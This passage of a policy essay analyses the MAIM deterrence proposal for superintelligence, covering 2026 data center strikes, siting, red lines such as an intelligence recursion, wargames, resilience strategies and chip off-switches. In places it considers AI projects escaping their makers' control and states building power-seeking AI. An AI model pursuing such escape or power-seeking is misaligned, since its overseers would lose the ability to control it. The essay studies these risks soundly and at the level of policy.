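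The sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex recovered about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. Building the data centers away from cities would have spared Vladimir the power cut but would not have prevented the data loss.

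These attacks threatened an AI developer's ability to train models. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used for training, and Vladimir housed the third, though Yandex has not said whether the drones damaged any of them. But Yandex is well behind the frontier, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian centers rather than as an effort to stop Russian AI.

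Governments with data centers under threat are looking at dispersing them or putting them underground, rather than simply moving them into the countryside. The Emirates is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). It has also considered building underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground. Hendrycks and colleagues want remote sites that remain open to attack, but a government worried enough about missiles to choose a remote site will probably want to protect it as well.

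### Whether cheaper attacks are likelier

Putting data centers far from cities would make an attack on them less terrible, but it would also remove a reason not to attack. A president who would never bomb a data center in Memphis might agree to bomb one in the desert, particularly if advisers promised that nobody would die. Supporters of MAIM can answer that a believable threat discourages the race, so there will be fewer projects to attack. Both could happen, with fewer bids for dominance but a greater chance that each one is attacked.

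An example with arbitrary numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a wider war would kill 10 million people.

| | Site in a city | Remote site |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the attack itself | 2,000 | 50 |
| Chance that it leads to a wider war | 3% | 1% |
| Expected deaths from a wider war | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Total expected deaths per attack | 302,000 | 100,050 |

With these numbers, remote siting saves lives unless it makes attacks about three times as likely. But if a strike on a remote site also had a 3 percent chance of causing a wider war, the total would be 300,050, and an increase in attacks of less than 1 percent would cancel the benefit. Deaths at the site hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on whether a government responds less fiercely to losing a data center when few of its citizens have died.

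Building data centers away from cities might not keep an attack on them from escalating. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a rival may consider an attack more escalatory than the attacker intended. The largest sites cost several times as much as an American aircraft carrier, and a government that lost such a site would be unlikely to treat the attack as minor just because the nearest town was 40 kilometers away.

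The wars of 2026 are only modest evidence on this question. Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers in large cities and in a small town, so nearby civilians do not seem to have deterred either side much, and each side's attacks gave the other an excuse. Russia was still attacking data centers in December. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) describes a drone strike on a center in Dnipro that, according to the Russian Defense Ministry, had helped the Ukrainian army process intelligence and satellite images. But these countries had been fighting for more than four years and had already attacked each other's power plants, refineries and warehouses. The United States and China are at peace, so a first strike on a data center would be a much larger step for them.

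A strike on a remote data center could still affect cities through the power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues put attacks on data centers and attacks on the power plants that supply them on the same rungs of their escalation ladder, and a plant that feeds a remote data center may also feed a city 200 kilometers away. Even an attack that hit only the computers could disrupt the grid, which has to match supply with demand from second to second. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power at once after a fault on a power line. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to act quickly to control the voltage. No blackout followed, but a strike on one of today's largest sites could remove a similar amount of demand without warning.

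A site with its own power plant and no outside customers would contain the damage much better. Developers already build gas turbines beside some data centers because they can't wait for a grid connection. Keeping customers off the site would be more expensive, and a rival would then know exactly which building held the research. Hendrycks and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that an American AI project in a desert compound would be easy to see by satellite, vulnerable to attack and certain to alarm China. A data center that closely followed their siting advice would look much like that compound.

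The best reply to the objection is that some governments may attack anyway. If China's leaders believed that an American project was about to end their rule, they might accept thousands of civilian deaths to stop it. Everyone would then be better off if the project were in the desert, where a strike, though still terrible, would be easier to keep from growing into a far worse war. This reply is convincing for a government that has already decided to attack, but the people living next to a data center may deter one that is still hesitating.

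## Whether exposure would deter a race

A remote, unprotected data center is easy to sabotage, but this deters its owner only if the owner believes a rival will attack and minds the loss enough to stop. In his 2025 essay for MIRI, David Abecassis draws on work by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr to list seven conditions for successful deterrence, and argues that MAIM fails several of them. Exposure to sabotage mainly helps meet the fourth condition.

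The table roughly matches these conditions with the seven contrasts that Wildeford and Delaney draw between nuclear deterrence and MAIM.

| Condition for deterrence | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A state can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress toward superintelligence is gradual |
| 2. Rivals can monitor the red line | Sensors detect incoming missiles | Projects may be hidden, or hard to judge even in the open |
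| 3. Rivals can communicate the red line | Both sides understand the standoff | Few governments think in these terms yet |
| 4. The threatening state is able to act | Its forces survive an attack and almost certainly get through | Its means of sabotage might not survive, or might not work |
| 5. The threatening state is willing to act | It knows whom to punish | AI can help an attacker to hide its identity |
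| 6. The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Weapons stay under their owners' control | A developer might lose control of its AI |
| 7. The threatened state weighs costs and benefits | No contrast drawn | No contrast drawn |

These conditions don't require certainty. Abecassis's example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States does not say exactly what it would do, but everyone would notice an invasion, and Beijing knows that the response could be very severe. He thinks MAIM's main weakness is in the first three conditions, which all concern the red line.

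### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's preferred red line is an intelligence recursion. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks expected a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks among the capabilities to watch.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. Once a state has automated researchers at work, the step from a permitted use of AI, such as writing software unaided, to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal may be short. He thinks a recursion could plausibly be over before a rival identified it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Delaney points out that China won't have time to react if progress is too fast, and that the United States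 may never gain a decisive lead if it is too slow.

A state could draw the line earlier, at the development of models capable of a recursion. But AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a company that makes a model better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can greatly improve a finished model with further training or better tools. A foreign government would have to judge what a model could do, and how much it might improve, from whatever its spies could find out.

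In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in a thousand small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Many of its benefits would take years to arrive, because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, no single moment would allow one state to dominate the rest. MAIM would then have no obvious red line, but much less need for one.

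The commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article gives a reason to doubt this. The threat to a rival comes from the gap in capability, and a recursion could turn a short gap in time into a large one in capability. If China is six months behind and American research becomes ten times faster, those six months equal five years of progress at the old pace.

### Whether the line has to be clear

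Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks, though they agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold.

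Their examples are less ambiguous than they look. Everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out half a country, and courts have largely defined "reasonable" over thousands of cases. Delaney has a closer parallel. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that nothing would happen.

In November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian bomber that, by the Turkish account, had spent 17 seconds in its airspace. Russia responded with economic sanctions and did not start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that early, limited sabotage would send a similar message about AI. But the Russians knew where the border was and who had fired. The victim of a covert attack on a training run might not know what limit it had crossed or who had attacked it, and that kind of ambiguity can be dangerous.

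Abecassis would move the line back to things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a similar proposal in TIME in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI that its members would enforce with airstrikes if necessary. Abecassis admits that an earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also be harder to introduce, because the United States and China already have many large data centers and would be over the line from the start. Hendrycks and Khoja say the inspections they propose could eventually support earlier lines with wider safety margins.

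### The recursion line in 2026

Figures from the American developer Anthropic allow a rough test of the recursion line. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said its model Claude "led" under 1 percent of its AI research in February and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so they could be quite inaccurate.

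Anthropic had not started a recursion in August, since a recursion is fully autonomous and people were still supervising Claude's work. But a worried rival would also want to know how much time it had left before one started.

The next table extends the trend in two ways, treating the February share as exactly 1 percent. In one case the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month. In the other it follows an S-curve, rising quickly in the middle and slowly near the end, as the adoption of new technologies often does. The last column gives the maximum research speedup, 1/(1 − *s*) for a share *s*, if Claude's part took no time and the human part took as long as before.

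| Share of research led by AI | Months after August 2026, steady rise | Months after August 2026, S-curve | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0 | 0 | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 2 times |
| 90% | 15 | 5.5 | 10 times |
| 99% | 17.5 | 9.5 | 100 times |

Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the curves' dates for reaching a 90 percent share differ by almost ten months. The speedup column is more worrying for MAIM because a rival watching for faster progress would see little of it until late. Even an AI that led half of the research could at most double the pace. Most of the acceleration comes as the share rises from 90 to 99 percent, which would take only two to four months.

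A rival would have found it hard to decide when to act. In February 2026 it had almost nothing to object to. By August it had good reason to increase its spying and to ask the American government what would happen next. An attack would have been hard to justify, because it would have hit one of several American developers over supervised work that Chinese companies were free to attempt themselves. Waiting for 90 percent would give the rival a much better case, but perhaps only a few months to attack, see whether the attack had worked, and try again.

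A decision to let AI systems choose and run experiments without human approval might be a better trigger than any percentage. A spy could report such a decision, and a government could explain to its public why it mattered. However, a company could make the change one team at a time, which would bring back the problem of gradual progress.

The rival would also need to know what was happening, and these figures were public only because Anthropic had published them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Even a government with good spies could draw the wrong conclusions from their reports. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that current methods can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing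 might follow American research closely and still be surprised by the result.

Communication has improved somewhat since Abecassis wrote. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The dialogue they agreed to in September could be used to discuss red lines. Neither government has publicly named an intelligence recursion as a red line.

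### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

If China were sure that the United States had crossed the line, it would have to choose between risking domination and risking war. Wildeford and Delaney think its leaders might choose to risk domination, because American policy has left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. They also note that a government would need to be very confident that superintelligence is dangerous before it treated a training run as an act of war.

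Delaney gives the best reasons to expect China to act. Governments usually put their survival first, and the United States has a record of overthrowing governments that it saw as threats to its core interests. An American promise to leave China alone would be hard to believe. One possible safeguard is to train American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a model without this rule, but Washington might not want to accept such a strict limit.

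Delaney also distinguishes between an advantage that would let the United States win any conflict and one that would let it win with almost no losses. With only the first, the United States might not find it worthwhile to topple the Chinese government, especially if a few Chinese warheads could reach American cities. A Chinese leader who believed this would have less reason to risk an attack.

Whether China's leaders would attack depends heavily on how likely they think domination is. Suppose they regard nuclear war as twice as bad as domination, and think an attack would halve the chance of being dominated. If they put that chance at 80 percent, an attack would lower it by 40 percentage points, which would justify up to a 20 percent risk of nuclear war. If they put it at 10 percent, an attack would lower it by only 5 points, which would justify at most a 2.5 percent risk. Leaders who are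 equally afraid of nuclear war could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about how likely domination is.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively. This reply may help a government justify an attack, but it doesn't make the attack less dangerous. Mazarr's later essay summarizes the commentary's main objections, which are that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to start a war over. The three wrote that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

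But a rival would not have to destroy every target or begin with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centers. Delaney agrees that cyberattacks have become a normal part of international politics, but says missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far from normal. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments learn what is at stake. They note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

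The easiest attacks to order are probably also the least decisive. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that very few cyberattacks have had a large impact, even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities. A government may therefore be willing to use only methods that annoy its rival without stopping it.

Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing, so Washington could mistake a real threat for a bluff. Starting with small attacks and escalating would help show that China was serious, but it would also give the United States time to protect its projects and to become angry enough to retaliate.

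### Whether the loss would be large enough

A state might believe the threat of sabotage and still race. If Rehman and colleagues are right that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, the state might as well continue until somebody stops it. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack arrived could then prevent the attack. This gives the state a reason to speed up as its rivals become more alarmed.

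Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much a government would expect to gain. Supporters of MAIM describe superintelligence as a route to permanent security for whoever gets it, and a government that believed this would be unlikely to give up because of possible delays. Stopping it would require threats against things other than AI, and such threats are more likely to lead to war.

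Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state races. They argue that paying for protection would slow the state down, and that rivals would learn more about its intentions from how it responded to early, limited sabotage.

This is a reasonable defense of sabotage, but it partly abandons the claim that sabotage deters a race, because the race it describes has not stopped. Slowing the race helps anyone who fears losing control of AI, because researchers get more time to make it safe. A government that fears domination by a rival benefits only if the rival loses more time. If both sides sabotage each other equally well, they may end up in the same relative positions a year later.

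The threat of sabotage might still deter leaders who dislike risk. Abecassis allows that a cautious government might turn down a gamble that looks good on average if the likely result is losing a huge investment or starting a war. But private companies do most of the racing, so a cautious government may leave them alone. It might think intervening is riskier, because that could spoil its chance of winning.

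### A 25 percent estimate

In December 2025 Delaney put numbers on the whole argument, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China attacks, and the attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If both of these happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

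He treats the three as "largely independent" and multiplies them to estimate about a 25 percent chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months.

He words the second and third figures as conditional probabilities. If they are, he doesn't need to assume independence, because the chance that three things all happen is always the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two.

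The assumption matters if the third figure is a general guess about American resolve. Delaney says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, and China can partly tell whether it would. China attacks 80 percent of the time if the United States would back down and 30 percent of the time if it wouldn't. Overall, China then attacks 60 percent of the time, which matches Delaney's second figure. But because China is more likely to attack when the United States would back down, the United States backs down in 80 percent of the cases where China attacks. This raises the final answer from 25 to about 34 percent.

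A bigger problem is that the 25 percent is the chance that China causes a delay of at least six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney's second premise already includes the delay, so by his own figures the chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down, is 70 percent times 60 percent, or 42 percent.

Neither figure includes the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the United States foresees the attacks and never races. Delaney mentions this possibility, but his second premise requires actual attacks. The figures also leave out attacks that China might make for other reasons, such as fear that the Americans would lose control of their AI, or during a war over Taiwan. These omissions make 25 percent look too low as an estimate of the chance of a six-month slowdown.

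The result is also sensitive to small changes. Lowering each of his three figures by 10 percentage points gives 15 percent, and raising each by 10 gives 39 percent. Delaney's numbers are most useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who agrees with him about China's fears but thinks China would almost never dare to attack should reject MAIM as a forecast, whatever they think of American resolve.

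### What players do in a crisis

RAND has been collecting a different kind of evidence by running games that put people in imagined AI crises. When Rich Girven described the series in RAND's AGI newsletter, it included 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play.

One scenario, Two Moonshots, resembles the situation MAIM addresses. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs in which participants advised the American president. The participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

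The players disagreed about how to respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, so quickly that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up American work. Players who cared more about safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

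This is mixed evidence for MAIM. Some players were willing to act against a rival's bid, as the theory predicts. But their choices depended heavily on what they already believed about AI, so a government planning a race could not easily predict how its rival would respond. Players also had to judge whether technical claims were true, including one from a company in their own country.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a second report from the series, describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Players chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That may be right, but these runs suggest that the victim's reaction would depend heavily on whom it suspected, and it could suspect the wrong country. Players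 in both RAND scenarios were only on the American side, so the results are not evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

An older game, Intelligence Rising, has separate teams for governments and companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games over four years and describe AI races as destabilizing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In these games at least, some players are willing to attack. Since players keep reaching that point, the prospect of an attack evidently doesn't always prevent the race.

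Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly but both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet the players end up sabotaging each other. Adding AI "wonder weapons," repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated rounds is a little surprising, since they often help players cooperate in such games. The outlook improves only when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control.

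### A temporary regime

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so a developer could eventually pass the old frontier without a large data center. The standoff would probably end in escalation unless the rivals also became less threatening to each other.

They still think deterrence deserves attention, because the alternative they oppose is a race. Even a temporary pause at the frontier would give researchers time to work on controlling advanced AI and governments time to prepare for it. They argue that racing is less attractive than it seems, since the winner might lose control of its AI or fail to dominate anyone. They express this with scores for two states. Each gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

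With those scores, a weak threat could be enough. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, so even a small expected loss from sabotage would make holding back the better choice. This avoids much of Abecassis's objection about potency, which assumes a state that badly wants to win. But a state that thinks its rival is already racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it will race too unless its expected loss from sabotage is greater than 1. Deterrence would therefore work best between governments that don't much want to race and need some assurance about each other.

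Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether MAIM would be safer overall, or whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Deterrence might also encourage states to build AI systems that seek power over a rival. Such systems could be harder for anyone to control, though states may build them anyway. They think the case for deterrence would be strongest if there were good evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's domination was close. But by then the leading state might need only a few more months to finish, and its rivals would have little time to convince it that their threats were serious.

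## Resilience as the opposite prescription

A government that doubts it can deter a rival from racing can prepare to survive the rival's success. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For AI projects, this means protecting them from sabotage, which MAIM's supporters advise against. Supporters of resilience also draw on the Cold War, but their precedent is the superpowers' effort to build nuclear forces that could survive an attack.

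### AGI Rideout

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose this approach for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Frelinger started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, and Mueller co-wrote the 2025 RAND commentary against MAIM.

In nuclear planning, a country that could ride out an attack did not have to respond the moment someone launched a weapon at it. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller explains that he and Frelinger have a slower process in mind. Governments in the 1950s feared a surprise attack that would disarm them, but by the late 1960s both superpowers could be fairly confident that no such attack would succeed.

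New equipment caused much of that change. The United States sent its first ballistic missile submarine on patrol in 1960 and had 41 by 1967. Both countries also moved missiles into underground silos, and the Soviet Union began to deploy modern missile submarines late in the decade. Leaders who trusted these forces could wait to find out whether a warning was false. Frelinger says the system became "more forgiving" of errors and misunderstandings, and that "time is an asset."

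Rideout would make American AI development harder to disrupt, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. It would also prepare the country to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. If Chinese AI found a way to track submarines, for example, the United States would need decoys or quieter submarines before China could rely on the method, but it would not need to stop the Chinese AI project. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, lists measures including hardening, dispersal, spare capacity and protection for key staff. It also mentions two new agencies, one to watch foreign AI and one to speed up the response.

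Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is not a strategy for winning the race or slowing it. Mueller compares AI development to shooting the rapids, where surviving is a large part of the task, and argues that governments have little control over the current and can't see far ahead. A plan to win the race assumes that winning brings lasting dominance, and a plan to slow it assumes that governments can do so. Rideout is meant to be useful whether or not those assumptions hold. Frelinger also worries that belief in a winner-takes-all race makes governments unpredictable, even if the belief is false.

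In the earlier model of sabotage, a rival attacks if *pD* is greater than *E*, so the two halves of the strategy can prevent an attack together even when neither would alone. Suppose that the chance of success *p* is 0.9, the harm prevented *D* is 100 and the cost *E* is 30. Protection that cuts *p* to 0.5 leaves *pD* at 50, and preparations that halve *D* leave it at 45, so the rival still attacks if only one is in place. Both together lower *pD* to 25, which is less than *E*, so the rival does not attack.

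But the two halves protect against different countries' attacks. American hardening lowers *p* for a Chinese attack, but *D* for that attack depends on how well China could cope with an American lead. American preparations to cope with a Chinese lead mainly make the United States less tempted to attack. Rideout would therefore calm a crisis best if China did something similar, or if the United States could convince China that it could survive an American lead.

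### Mazarr's mutual restraint

Mazarr gives reassurance a larger role. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike. MAIM would make such strikes a permanent threat. He concedes that both superpowers looked for ways to escape this condition, but thinks their political leaders always knew a large nuclear attack would be futile.

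His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and the United States avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programs, watches for misuse and loss of control, and improves its ability to identify attackers.
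- **Staying even.** It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** It hides, disperses and defends AI infrastructure, and it prepares the rest of society with better cybersecurity, protected power and water systems, and practice at working when systems fail.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important element. Part of its purpose is to guarantee retaliation by a wide range of means, so that no one expects to get away with an attack.

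He prefers resilience to threats of preventive attack mainly because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. The dangers would then come as a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist's pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or a model that causes harm without anyone intending it. Few of these would come from a rival government, and bombing a Chinese data center would do little about most of them. He also sees little sign that either government expects a sudden defeat. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and according to most reports, Chinese experts think widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model.

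The plan has internal tensions. Mazarr wants each side to know a lot about the other's projects, but also wants the United States to hide parts of its own. A promise not to attack is reassuring only if the other side believes it, and he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. Staying even is also hard when neither side can measure the gap. If each government adds a margin for safety, both will race to keep up with their worst estimate of the other.

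Mazarr acknowledges that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change his assessment. His strategy would still leave a country better prepared than doing nothing would, but his case against preventive attack depends heavily on there being no such threshold.

### Hardening backed by retaliation

A state could also protect its AI project without promising restraint. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardens its projects, and makes it hard for China to tell how advanced they are or where to strike.

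They do not endorse this and call it risky, but add that it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders. Its attraction is that it keeps a decisive American victory possible. They write that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. An American president who slowed down under a Chinese threat might also look weak at home.

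The threat of retaliation is hardest to rely on when the stakes are highest. Suppose that sabotage has an even chance of working, that attempting it would do China 30 units of harm apart from any nuclear risk, and that nuclear war would do it 10,000. If stopping the American project would spare China 100 units of harm, a 0.2 percent chance of nuclear war is enough to make sabotage not worth attempting. If it would spare China 1,000, the chance has to be about 4.7 percent. The threat would have to be more than twenty times as believable, even though retaliating would not restore the ruined project.

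A government that conceals its AI projects also loses the ability to prove that it is not racing. Mazarr's plan has the same problem, but he at least combines concealment with a promise not to attack. In the plan that Wildeford and Delaney describe, China would see bunkers, silence and nuclear threats from a country that might be trying to dominate it.

### Whether hardening invites panic

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the urge to sabotage on the race itself, so they would expect hardening and secrecy to leave the fear in place and remove the calmer ways of acting on it. A rival that saw a data center being built underground would also have a reason to attack before it was finished, because an attack might not work afterward.

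Iran's nuclear program offers a partial test. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" as it moved centrifuges into the underground site at Fordow. The prospect of losing a military option led to public talk of an early strike, as supporters of MAIM would predict. But Israel did not attack until 2025, and in the meantime governments negotiated limits on the program.

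Frelinger responds to the fear of panic by arguing that robust forces removed the sense of urgency in the Cold War. A leader who expects to be able to handle a future problem does not have to gamble now. Mazarr similarly argues that confidence in one's own position weakens the motive for preventive war. He asked ChatGPT to summarize his strategy and approved of the summary, which warns that threats of disruption may encourage secrecy and arms racing. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its project, so MAIM could produce the race between hardened, opaque projects that its supporters fear.

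These answers are more convincing about a world where both sides are already resilient than about how to get there. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 happened while the superpowers were still building the forces that later made crises calmer. An AI project might go through a similar period. In the earlier model, the worst outcomes came when sabotage had a 30 to 80 percent chance of success. If hardening lowered that chance steadily from 90 to 20 percent over four years, the project would spend almost three years in the dangerous range.

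Hardening early would help, because a rival has less reason to attack while superintelligence still looks distant. *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that even then, Beijing could interpret American hardening as preparation for a breakout.

Protecting the rest of society should cause less alarm than protecting the AI project. A hospital that can work without the internet doesn't stop China from sabotaging a training run, so even supporters of MAIM could accept that kind of resilience. It could still weaken deterrence somewhat, because a country that could withstand retaliation more easily might feel freer to race. This resembles the old worry about defending cities.

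### Off-switches and earlier red lines

Hardening takes away a rival's power to stop a project. Other proposals, such as the joint off-switches that *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions, would keep that power in a different form.

An off-switch built into AI chips could stop them from training models unless they received a new digital license every 30 days. The American and Chinese governments would both have to sign each license, which would cover both countries. If China believed that an American company had begun an intelligence recursion, it could withhold its signature, and large training runs would stop in both countries within a month. This would not require breaking into a laboratory or damaging anything, and the chips could start again after a false alarm. Losing its own training runs too should discourage China from using the switch frivolously.

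A state that was far behind would be much less reluctant to use a switch that stopped both AI programs. It might gladly stop both indefinitely, so the leading state would probably insist on a time limit or a commission to settle disputes. Either side might also use the switch as a weapon in a war over Taiwan, especially if it stopped chips that ran ordinary services.

The millions of chips already in use would be another problem, unless owners could fit them with the lock. Suppose total computing capacity doubled every year and all new chips had the lock. After three years, the unlocked chips would provide only an eighth of the capacity. But if the computing power needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, those chips could then do what would take about 23 times as many of them today.

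Location could serve as a cruder switch. On the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean discuss their plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which includes "mutually assured compute destruction" and would put American data centers in Mongolia. Chinese forces could presumably reach them easily. The data centers would still be exposed to attack, but both sides would have arranged this deliberately, and the owner could not quickly move them back.

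In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis proposed earlier red lines, at chip production or the concentration of hardware, which would also change the aim. MAIM is meant to stop dangerous projects while advanced AI development continues, whereas his red lines would prevent that development altogether.

A state that crossed such an early line would still be far from superintelligence, so its rivals would have time to complain, negotiate and threaten before they had to act. But the most important chip factories are in Taiwan and supply American companies, so a government that attacked them would be attacking a third party. Controls on chipmaking machines would be a less violent way to enforce the same limit.

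A limit on concentrated hardware would also conflict with MAIM, which works best if frontier projects stay in a few large sites. Capping the size of each site would give developers a reason to spread training over many small ones, so governments would need to limit total hardware as well.

Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a believable promise to share the benefits of AI. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, gives a reason to want such promises early. Sytsma and Moon model two states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI companies, then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. They find that a state without good domestic oversight cannot prove its compliance even if it wants to. They also find that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears to get closer,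 because less time remains to punish a cheater.

Some arbitrary numbers illustrate the last point. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of 30, and that punishment brings a loss of 10 a year until AGI arrives. The threat of punishment then deters cheating only while AGI is more than three years away if detection is certain, or more than six years away if the chance of detection is 50%. When AGI is closer than that, an agreement would need penalties that continue after it arrives, such as losing a share of the benefits.

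### Three cases

In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) sorts possible American approaches to superintelligence into seven types, including deterrence and a moratorium, and argues that each relies on unresolved assumptions. Exposure, resilience and joint control also rely on unresolved assumptions. The table compares their likely results in three invented cases involving the United States and China. Joint control here means off-switches or earlier red lines that both countries already observe.

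| Case | Exposure | Resilience | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow and even race | False alarms and needless attacks | Time to adapt to each advance | Safety at the price of delayed benefits |
| A sudden lead by one state | A chance to interrupt the leader | Too little time to adapt | A halt, unless the leader breaks the agreement |
| A project escaping its makers' control | A violent and possibly late attempt to stop it | Less damage, but a harder project to shut down | A shutdown that both states want |

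In the slow-race scenario, the two countries stay within six months of each other for ten years, and each new capability takes a year or more to affect their armed forces. Resilience does best here because neither country has much to gain from an attack and each has time to copy or counter what the other develops. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly treats resilience and risk management as central to competing in AI. Resilience keeps this advantage only if both governments believe that the race is slow, because one that expected a sudden leap might attack anyway.

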